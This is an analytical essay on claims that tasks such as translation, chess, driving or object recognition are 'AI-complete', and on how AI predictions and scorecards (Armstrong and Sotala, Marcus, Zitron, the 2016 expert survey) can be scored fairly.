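Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time machine translation researchers, concluded in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His argument rests on the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy called John who finds his lost toy box. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could make that choice. To do so in general, a program would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he thought the idea of giving a machine one was absurd.

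Bar-Hillel was wrong that no program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in "The box was in the pen", since today's language models do so easily. But he may have been right that good translation takes broad knowledge of the world. He did not foresee that a program could pick up much of that knowledge from huge quantities of text. If language models count as general, their success fits the view that translation needs general intelligence.

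It is also uncertain when machines met his standard. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that computers could translate most passages to "at least an understandable level", a much lower standard than his. In 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues soon found that professional translators preferred the human versions when they read whole articles rather than single sentences. Microsoft's system could only translate, so it would have refuted the claim if it had met the standard. If language models were the first to meet it, they refuted the claim only if they lack general intelligence.

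Nancy Ide and Jean Véronis traced the difficulty of word-sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word a writer intended, back to Bar-Hillel. In 1998 they wrote that people had described the task as "AI-complete", meaning that researchers could solve it only by first solving all the hard problems in AI. Ide and Véronis reported this claim without endorsing it as their own prediction.

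In 2020 Michele Bevilacqua and Roberto Navigli presented a program that chose the right dictionary sense of a word just over 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human annotators agree with each other when the dictionary draws fine distinctions. They built it on a language model, but it could only label words, and nobody considers it general.

### Photographs, roads, reviews and puzzles

In July 2010 a computer-science dictionary blog listed object recognition among the problems "hypothesised" to be AI-complete. Five years later Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. The human error rate usually cited for comparison, 5.1 per cent, came from one volunteer who had trained himself on the categories.

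Mitchell (2021) points out in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, so when a program beats the human score, headlines announce that machines have the skill. But the program may have learned statistical shortcuts that work only on that test. The 2015 result therefore refutes the claim about object recognition if the standard is sorting photographs into categories, but not if it is recognising whatever a person could recognise.

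The record for driving contains both kinds of error. Mitchell quotes Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promising in 2019 that over a million fully self-driving cars would be on the road a year later. In a 2022 interview at the TED conference, he said that full self-driving required solving real-world AI. By then he had to explain why his product was late, so his claim may have come more from frustration than from an argument about what driving requires. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix since 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can.

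Some lists include peer review, in which scientists check each other's papers before publication, because of a 2017 *Wired* article by Nick Stockton headlined "If AI Can Fix Peer Review in Science, AI Can Do Anything". Read literally, that is an AI-completeness claim, but headlines exaggerate, and nobody has stated what would count as fixing peer review. Language models now write reviews of papers, and people would disagree about whether that is a fix or a new problem.

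In a Bongard problem, the solver has to find the rule that separates six diagrams on the left from six on the right. Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that this skill lies very close to the core of "pure" intelligence, and Kristina Šekrst discussed the puzzles in a 2020 book chapter on AI-completeness. In tests from 2024, the best models solved fewer than half of a standard set of 100, but models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

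The table lists the claims by task, including those that still stand. It also includes the two tasks in the Jargon File and, from the 2010 entry, the task of dealing with unexpected circumstances in the real world.

| Task | Claimant and year | Wording | Strength of claim | Status in late 2026 | Date of fall | First system to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Shannon, 1950 | A "wedge" into harder problems | No claim of need | Done | 1997 | Narrow: tree search |
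| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | Success would seem to reach the "core" of intellect | Suggestive | Done | 1997 | Narrow: tree search |
| Unbeatable chess | Hofstadter, 1979 | "Programs of general intelligence" | Need, as speculation | Refuted | 1997 | Narrow: tree search |
| Go | Johnson, 1997 | A "sign" of real AI | Suggestive | Done | 2016 | Narrow: neural networks and search |
| High-quality translation | Bar-Hillel, 1960 | No "imaginable program" | Impossible without vast knowledge | Disputed | 2018 at the earliest | Translation system or language model |
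| Word senses | Unnamed people, reported in 1998 | "AI-complete" | Need, second-hand | Refuted on a standard test | 2020 | Narrow: neural network |
| Object recognition | Dictionary blog, 2010 | "Hypothesised" | Need, hedged | Refuted on a standard test | 2015 | Narrow: neural network |
| Seeing as well as a human | Jargon File, 1991 | "Presupposes" strong AI | Need | Open | – | – |
| Using language as well as a human | Jargon File, 1991 | "Presupposes" strong AI | Need | Disputed | 2020s | Language model |
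| Driving anywhere | Musk, 2022 | Requires real-world AI | Close to need | Open | – | – |
| Peer review | Stockton, 2017 | Then AI "Can Do Anything" | Need, in a headline | Unscorable | – | – |
| Bongard problems | Hofstadter, 1979 | Close to the core of "pure" intelligence | Suggestive, later listed as AI-complete | Unsettled | – | – |
| Unexpected circumstances | Dictionary blog, 2010 | "Hypothesised" | Need, hedged | Open | – | – |

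Four rows cover chess and Go, the most famous examples, and in those rows only Hofstadter clearly claimed that general intelligence is necessary. Without the other three, ten rows remain. Machines that everyone considers narrow have refuted three of the ten claims, two are in dispute because of language models, four are open or unsettled, and one is unscorable. Three of the nine scorable claims are therefore refuted, or five for someone who considers language models narrow. Neither figure is a base rate, because these tasks are on the list only because somebody remembered them.

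### Hofstadter's ten questions

A cohort study avoids this problem by choosing cases before their outcomes are known and following all of them. Hofstadter's speculation about chess was the fourth of the "Ten Questions and Speculations" he published in 1979. Davis remembered it because of Deep Blue, and Roitblat also mentions only chess. The table gives scores for all ten.

| Question | Hofstadter's answer in 1979 | Score in late 2026 |
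|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a program write beautiful music? | Yes, but not until it has emotions as complex as ours | Unscorable, because judges disagree about beauty |
| 2. Will programmers write emotions into a machine explicitly? | No, emotions arise indirectly from how a mind is organised | Unscorable |
| 3. Will a thinking computer add fast? | Perhaps not | Mixed, if language models count as thinking |
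| 4. Will chess programs beat everyone? | Only if they have general intelligence | Refuted in 1997 |
| 5. Could someone make it smarter, or keener on baseball, by changing particular places in its memory? | No | Probably wrong, if language models count |
| 6. Could someone tune it to act like a particular person? | No, it will have a stable personality | Probably wrong, if language models count |
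| 7. Will it have a "heart", or only senseless loops? | Only loops are visible at the lowest level | Unscorable |
| 8. Will AI become superintelligent? | "I don't know" | No prediction |
| 9. Will it differ from people? | Probably more than most people differ from each other | Probably right, if language models count |
| 10. Will building it explain intelligence and consciousness? | "Sort of" | Unscorable |

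Only the answers about chess and music have the form of an AI-completeness claim. Hofstadter thought that a composer program would have to make its own way through the world and feel what it lived through. He was troubled in the 1990s when David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which recombined patterns from a composer's works, wrote pieces in the style of Chopin that fooled some trained musicians. Music could count as a second refutation if the standard is fooling musicians, but not if it is writing music as good as Chopin's best. By the strict count, the chess claim has been refuted and the music claim can't be scored.

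Questions 3, 5, 6 and 9 concern what an intelligent program would be like, so they can be scored only if one exists. Question 5 came close to being tested in 2024, when Anthropic's researchers found a pattern inside a language model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Hofstadter had expected an intelligent program to be oblivious to changes in particular memory elements, but this pattern was spread across many of them, so the result may not contradict him. Anyone who does use it as evidence against him has to accept that a language model is the sort of intelligent program he had in mind, and so cannot dismiss language models as narrow when counting refuted AI-completeness claims.

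### What early entries called AI-complete

The other cohort consists of the 12 tasks that people named when explaining the term "AI-complete". Erik Mueller named daydreaming in 1987, and the Jargon File named vision and natural language in 1991. The revised version of Stuart Shapiro's 1992 article added problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, and robotics. The 2010 entry added object recognition, text mining, translation, word-sense disambiguation, and dealing with unexpected circumstances.

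Five of the twelve items, daydreaming, problem solving, knowledge representation, learning and text mining, can't be scored because nobody stated what a machine would have to do. Programs have been solving problems and extracting information from text for decades, but nobody could agree on which program would count as success. Of the seven scorable items, narrow systems have done two, object recognition and word-sense disambiguation, at least to the standard of the usual tests. Natural language and translation are in dispute because of language models. Vision, robotics and unexpected circumstances are still open.

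Narrow machines have refuted two of the seven claims (29 per cent), or four (57 per cent) if language models count as narrow. Even if the seven were a random sample of independent claims, two refutations would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 71 per cent. The claims are not independent, since translation and word senses are both parts of natural language.

Outcomes also differ by the age of the entry. Both refuted claims come from the 2010 entry, although people had described word-sense disambiguation as AI-complete by 1998. None of the seven items named between 1987 and 1992 has been solved by a machine that everyone agrees is narrow. This may be partly because those entries name whole areas of research, which no single program can finish.

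### A list written in hindsight

Togelius (2020), in *A very short history of some times we solved AI*, lists six programs and sarcastically describes the excitement each one caused.

- **Logic Theorist** (1956) proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a foundational work of mathematical logic.
- **Karl Sims' creatures** (1994, though Togelius gives the year as 1991) evolved new ways of moving in a simulated world.
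- **Deep Blue** (1997) beat the world chess champion.
- **AlphaGo** (2016) beat the best players of Go.
- **GPT-2 and GPT-3** (2019 and 2020) wrote long, coherent texts. Togelius gives both the same paragraph, word for word.

All six succeeded, but Togelius calls the list "very selective" and says these were the first things he could think of. He wrote it to make a point about researchers who cry wolf, not to provide a sample of AI-completeness claims.

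None of the six entries names a person who had said beforehand that the task needed general intelligence. The entry on Sims describes no task, only the hope that evolved creatures might become as intelligent as people. The AlphaGo entry is mainly about what else the program might learn, since a later version also played chess. The entries on Logic Theorist, Deep Blue and the two language models imply that mathematics, chess or coherent writing takes intelligence, but the imaginary speaker draws that conclusion after the machine has succeeded. Mitchell quotes people who reacted the same way, hailing Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution.

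This reaction depends on an AI-completeness claim. Someone who believes that only an intelligent player can win at chess, and then sees a machine win, must either conclude that the machine is intelligent or give up the belief. Togelius's excited observers first conclude that the machine is intelligent, but most people later give up the belief. A list of such episodes shows that many people were willing to drop the belief, but not how many similar beliefs about other tasks were correct.

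A compiler could correct for some of this by looking for each claim's earliest written source and dropping every task without one. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still champion, shows why this is difficult. It describes chess as "a domain thought to be uniquely human" without saying who thought so. Its author was confident that a machine would win within a few years. Some of the people closest to the work had stopped believing the claim before Deep Blue refuted it.

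### The critic who was mostly right

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and AI*, a combative RAND Corporation paper that compared artificial intelligence research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues later reread the original text to see how accurate it had been, and found that Dreyfus was right about a good deal.

1. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, because the field went through repeated cycles of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulties.
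2. He thought that decent chess programs were still a long way off.
3. He said that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that understanding a sentence depends on its context.
4. He recognised that people rely on unconscious processes to identify objects.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that Dreyfus had pushed his conclusions too far. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought that progress would eventually need machines that were not digital. By 2014 digital computers had beaten the best human players at chess and had won at *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz full of wordplay. Dreyfus later insisted that he had never called such achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues give this claim no weight, because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

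Most people in AI remember Dreyfus for losing a game of chess in 1967 to MacHack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dreyfus had mentioned in his paper that a ten-year-old had beaten an earlier program, so his defeat made a good story, and AI researchers were still telling it decades later. The game took place on a particular day, and somebody wrote down the moves.

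Nothing comparable happened when Dreyfus was right. Computers failed to understand ambiguous sentences for decades, so no single day marked the failure. A researcher who spent 1975 trying to make a program interpret pronouns, and gave up, had no reason to announce that Dreyfus had been correct. He therefore gets no credit for those years in the tally. He would in a survival curve, which includes how long each claim stood as well as whether it fell. In the tally, a claim made in 1965 that fell after 50 years counts the same as the claim about object recognition, which fell after five.

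Armstrong and colleagues do not think the AI researchers of 1965 were foolish to ignore Hubert Dreyfus. He had no expertise in computing and contradicted nearly everyone who did, and most predictions by such outsiders are wrong. But they say the researchers should have accepted that he might be right and watched for the cycle he had described, of success, excitement, difficulty and stalling.

A claim like his leaves a record while it stands only if someone keeps checking it. The Jargon File's editors did this for their two tasks whenever they changed the year in the entry, though it surprised no one that the tasks were still unsolved.

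## Predictions people volunteered, and scorecards of them

Collecting predictions published before the outcome was known avoids the hindsight in lists of fallen tasks. Such a collection still includes only what people chose to publish, and most of the predictions are about when human-level AI would arrive, not what any particular task requires. But researchers have studied these predictions much more closely than AI-completeness claims, and they offer some evidence about who makes public predictions and how many of those predictions can be scored.

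### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone gave a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year. Some people had predicted something a little weaker or stronger than human-level AI, and he left those dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. He also had to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. A prediction made in 1980 becomes 1995 on the first reading and 2010 on the second.

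The predicted dates varied so much that experts often differed by fifty years. About a third fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, including 21 of the 62 attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 others. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and the predicted date was within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them. They mainly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

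Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. The data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight entries. That entry appeared for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts, and Sotala agreed that misreading this column probably caused the mistake.

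"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition alone. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while an amateur who trusted the experts counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec all appeared in both groups. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously wrong for this reason, but another 30 were dubious for other reasons.

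Armstrong then divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But the groups no longer look alike, so the data no longer support the finding that expertise makes no difference. They are too sparse to support a very precise finding in its place; Armstrong called them "incredibly sparse". The percentages match groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13 per cent in the last group a single prediction. With groups that small, the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers could be due to chance.

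AI-completeness claims are not among the 95 predictions. In Armstrong and Sotala's classification, they belong under "issues and metastatements", along with the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a new understanding of how knowledge works. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala left that category for later work.

### Who speaks up

Even a perfectly recorded set of predictions may differ from what people believed at the time. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect that early dates are published more often than late ones.

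People are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although this probably doesn't reflect what most people think. Similarly, someone who expects AI very soon, or not for centuries, can write a more surprising book than someone with an ordinary opinion. This would put too many predictions at both extremes. Worry makes only the early predictions more common, since someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to talk about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers like alarming books.

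Other predictions disappear when someone compiles the data. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing Test by 2029. An earlier version of the Singularity Institute's dataset included Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. Only the people who chose the first answer were included, and they would have been recorded as predicting 40 years if the question had used that number.

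AI Impacts has at least partly corrected for this, but a collector can't correct for opinions that nobody wrote down. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the other five won't. A collector would find five predictions centred on the 2020s, although the ten authors' expectations are centred on 2050.

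Surveys should suffer less from these effects. People usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and then answer all of them whether or not they have anything surprising to say. AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the median date given for human-level AI is less than a decade earlier in public statements than in surveys.

However, comparing volunteered predictions with surveys can't reveal a bias that both share. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people are more likely to join a field if they already expect it to progress quickly. The median AGI researcher in the dataset was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Of 41 statements made since 2000, 29 came from one of these two groups, and about 80 per cent of surveys also targeted them. If their optimism led them into the field, the dates predicted in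 both the statements and the surveys are too early.

AI Impacts could not rule out that AGI researchers expect AI sooner because they know more about it, so it treats the two-decade gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. To separate optimism from knowledge, someone would need to know what the researchers believed before they joined the field, or wait until human-level AI arrives and see who was right.

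These estimates don't apply to AI-completeness claims, because a claim about what a task requires can't be early or late. People's reasons for speaking up probably do apply. Hardly anyone writes that raising a child needs general intelligence, because hardly anyone doubts it. People call a task AI-complete when somebody else thinks a machine might soon do it, as Latent Space did when it warned founders away from certain products, or when a product is late, as Musk did with driving. If so, published claims tend to concern tasks that are closer to what machines can do than the tasks nobody argues about. Even if the collector found every published claim, a larger share of them would turn out to be wrong than of all beliefs that a task needs general intelligence.

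Denials of AI-completeness are also missing from the record. An engineer who built a chess program in the 1970s because search seemed sufficient had little reason to publish the opinion that chess did not need general intelligence. If two of ten experts claimed in print that chess needed it and the other eight disagreed without publishing, the record would show only the two who were wrong. Their claims would still be false, but they would be poor evidence that experts in general can't judge what a task requires.

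It is less clear how joining the field would affect opinions about AI-completeness. One optimist might become an AI researcher because they expect narrow methods to solve the interesting tasks soon, and another because they expect general intelligence to arrive soon and solve them all together. They would disagree about whether any of the tasks was AI-complete.

### What the famous predictions said in context

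In a 2016 review of the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser read many of the forecasts in their original sources. He concluded that the field was overoptimistic between 1956 and 1973, but that some of the best-known examples make it look more overoptimistic than it was.

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with others face to face. But Simon based that expectation on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its lead is greatest or its lag is smallest. On that principle, people could keep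 those jobs even if machines did them better, so Simon was still making a sweeping claim about what machines would be able to do.

The other example is weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, Brad Darrach, recalled that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot the article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A careful collector would leave the quotation out but still count Minsky as an optimist, because in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

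Muehlhauser also quotes a 1983 retelling by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that early AI researchers were "explicit in their faith" that the essence of great chess was the core of human intellectual behaviour. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written in 1958 only that a successful chess machine would "seem" to have reached that core. The 1983 version left out this hedge before any machine had refuted the claim, so someone who relied on it would record a firmer claim than the researchers had published.

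Survey evidence from the time is also less striking than the quotations. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. Researchers who had become more cautious would then have left fewer predictions to collect than those who were still enthusiastic.

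The predictions also come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. About 70 per cent of the individual forecasts that Muehlhauser looked at came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The statistician I. J. Good supplied several. In 1962 he guessed that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978. In 1965 he thought an "ultraintelligent machine" more likely than not by the end of the century, and in 1970 he put it at about 1994, give or take ten years. A tally might count these as three separate failed predictions, although they are one man's opinion at different times.

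### Two thousand claims scored by language models

The largest effort to score everything one commentator has said covers Gary Marcus, who has criticised the AI industry on his Substack newsletter since May 2022. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. It found that Marcus was more right than wrong on the claims that could be checked.

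The results varied by subject. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, davegoldblatt reported that the models judged 57 per cent of 120 claims about hallucination (language models stating false things as fact) to be supported, and 41 per cent of 63 claims about an AI investment bubble to be contradicted. He thought the specific technical criticisms were Marcus's best work.

Other users noticed that many of the claims marked "supported" could hardly have received any other verdict, such as "the general public hasn't quite realized what's not possible yet" and "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." A scorecard should leave out such claims, because no event would count against them and marking them as correct raises the score. Suppose a commentator makes 40 testable claims, half of which prove correct, and 60 claims that are vague or obvious. The score is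 50 per cent if the scorer leaves out the vague and obvious claims, and 80 per cent if the scorer marks them as supported.

Nobody can easily check how the models handled such cases. Claude scored the 2,218 claims by its own judgement and stored the verdicts without reasons or sources. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from the AI companies. One user thought these documents were unlikely to confirm criticism of the companies. When asked why a claim about the dangers of Tesla's product names was marked as supported, davegoldblatt mentioned government investigations and documented crashes, but agreed that none of this was in the dataset. He called it "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". He also acknowledged that a language model was scoring claims about language models, and had no good answer to that.

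The bubble claims are also hard to score. If a post predicts a crash without saying when, a scorer who marks it as contradicted in March 2026 has given it a deadline that its author did not. Scorers can make the opposite mistake with AI-completeness claims by counting an open claim as supported. For example, a scorer might say the evidence supports the claim that household work needs general intelligence because no narrow robot can do it.

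### A prediction that came true either way

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu scored the predictions of Zitron, another critic of the industry. Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failed predictions on Reddit and suspected that whoever made it might have chosen the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts they came from. In several cases he thought ChatGPT had misread a post in a way that made the prediction look wrong. He also removed unfalsifiable predictions.

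One prediction on the Reddit list was that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. The list counted it as a failure because OpenAI did not collapse. Luu read the original post and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so on a literal reading the prediction was correct. Luu left it out, since any company that spends more than it earns must find more money or fail.

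Zitron also wrote that Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini, its AI assistant, was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Anyone can score that prediction because it involves a specific number. Luu also counts Zitron's certainty as evidence of overconfidence.

Some scorecards are wrong by much more than these disputes suggest. Kurzweil's admirers often cite an accuracy of 86 per cent for his predictions, but Luu scored the same predictions at 7 per cent.

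### Forecasts written to be graded

A forecaster can prevent many of these arguments by writing predictions that are easy to grade. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each naming an event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later, the report marks each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and gives a reason. The wording of the predictions does not change after publication.

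The writers have made 78 predictions since 2018, of which nine are still open. They graded the other 69 themselves, as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Their score is 48 per cent if only full hits count, 57 per cent with half credit for partials, and 67 per cent if partials count as hits. For the ten predictions made in 2025, with two hits and five partials, the score ranges from 20 to 70 per cent depending on how partials are counted. The writers advise readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

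The list is complete, so readers can be sure it includes the failures. Its hit rate is still not a base rate for predictions about AI in general, because it depends on how bold the writers choose to be. They deliberately choose unlikely events, since predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but tell readers nothing.

Many of the misses came true later. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. A short deadline is harsh on a forecast of this kind, but it would be far too lenient on an AI-completeness claim. In the earlier example, where every claim is false and about 2.3 per cent are refuted each year, a scorer who checked after one year would find almost 98 per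 cent not yet refuted.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Marcus's most disputed claim is the title of his March 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, trains neural networks with many layers. Many people in the field thought these models would keep improving as developers added data and computing power. Marcus restated his case in Fortune (2025), saying that in the article's central passage he had found "serious holes in the scaling argument", the first of which concerned what the improving measures actually measured.

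In 2025 Marcus judged the article "bang on" in most respects, although it had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research would work. After the disappointing Llama 4 came out, the AI writer Andriy Burkov declared that "Model and data size scaling are over". In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, Marcus took this as confirming the core of what he had predicted. According to frontpage, the dataset's compiler, davegoldblatt, thought that the evidence contradicted this group of claims more strongly than any other, and that Marcus had repeated them more often as the contradictions accumulated. Hacker News users were divided. One called the claim Marcus's unforgivable mistake, while another thought that deep learning had indeed hit a wall, because language models still couldn't count.

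They judged different statements. If the claim means that systems based on deep learning would soon stop improving, it was wrong, as the progress in coding and video that Luu describes shows. If it means that adding more data and making models larger would bring smaller gains, Burkov's remark supports it, although a single disappointing model is weak evidence. Marcus also credits the article with anticipating the need for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules.

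That last reading resembles an AI-completeness claim, because it implies that reliable reasoning needs a particular kind of system, and it is the hardest to score. Today's coding agents pair a language model with ordinary software that runs and checks the code it writes. One user argued that these agents are the neurosymbolic systems Marcus had asked for, in which case their success would confirm his claim. Someone who thinks of them as language models with a few added tools could count the same success against him. Similarly, when a language model does a supposedly AI-complete task, people who disagree about whether it has general intelligence can score the result in opposite ways.

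Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a testable statement from a vague one. Their example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that AI is impossible because a program could never recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that its rules cannot prove. They replace this with the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, and that programmers will have to deal with it. The new version is testable and more likely to be true, but much weaker than Lucas's claim. Armstrong and Sotala warn scorers not to strengthen an argument they dislike or weaken one they favour. Marcus and his critics could each accuse the other of doing that to the 2022 article.

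If no reading satisfies both sides, the claim is unscorable and a careful scorer leaves it out, which can change the results considerably. Of the 12 tasks named in early explanations of "AI-complete", five were too vague to score, and narrow machines had done two of the other seven, or 29 per cent. If all 12 had been scorable, the share would have been between 17 and 58 per cent, depending on how many of the five vague tasks narrow machines were judged to have done.

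Specific claims may also be easier to refute than vague ones. The photographs and human error rate that made object recognition scorable also gave Microsoft's engineers a precise target for a narrow program. The same is true of choosing between dictionary senses of a word. Daydreaming has no agreed test, so nobody can build a program to pass it. A scorecard that includes only specific claims will therefore tend to contain the ones that were easiest to refute.

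## Tasks and bets fixed in advance

Nobody wrote down all the AI-completeness claims at the start, so there is no total to compare with the number of tasks machines have since done. A list fixed in advance provides that total. It keeps the tasks machines fail at alongside those they can do, and nobody can reword a task after seeing what machines can do. The most closely scored list of this kind dates from 2016.

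### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with three colleagues. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them, about one in five, answered. As with other surveys, the urge to say something striking should distort these answers less than it distorts volunteered predictions.

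The 32 tasks in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are worded fairly precisely. One is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and another is to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

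Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person received four tasks at random, so about 44 people forecast each task, or 22 in each version of the question. The two versions often produced inconsistent forecasts. People asked for a number of years gave machines an even chance of composing a US Top 40 song within ten years, while those asked for a probability gave them a 27.5 per cent chance.

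All 32 forecasts started at the same time, so there is no need to correct for younger claims, as a survival curve does. The list directly shows the share of tasks done after six or ten years.

### Scoring the first six years

In February 2023, Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, checked all 32 tasks against what laboratories had publicly shown. The forecasts were six and a half years old, but he used what they predicted for the five-and-a-half-year mark, because a laboratory might take another year to carry out a task once it became feasible. He judged that machines had done 10 tasks, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The median forecasts implied about nine.

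He then calculated a Brier score, which measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Levermore also tested what the panel would have scored with different dates.

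| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the panel gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times earlier | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times earlier | 0.29 |
| Forecasts shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, first gave the panel a score of 0.19, and an AI Impacts blog still carries that version. The later score is 0.21. On 3 March 2023, after a reader questioned two verdicts, he changed StarCraft II to not done and explaining a program's moves in a game to done. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because the penalty for a 50 per cent forecast is 0.25 either way. The panel had given the other task only a 10 per cent chance, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 tasks. That change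 from one disputed verdict is as large as some of the differences in the table.

Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well and had some idea which areas would advance fastest, but the second claim has only weak support. The 0.31 came from a single random shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Machines had done four of the eight tasks to which the panel gave at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. So the panel knew something about the order, but its bolder forecasts cancelled most of the benefit. Anyone who had given every task the same 28 per cent chance, the rate for nine successes out of 32, would have scored 0.22.

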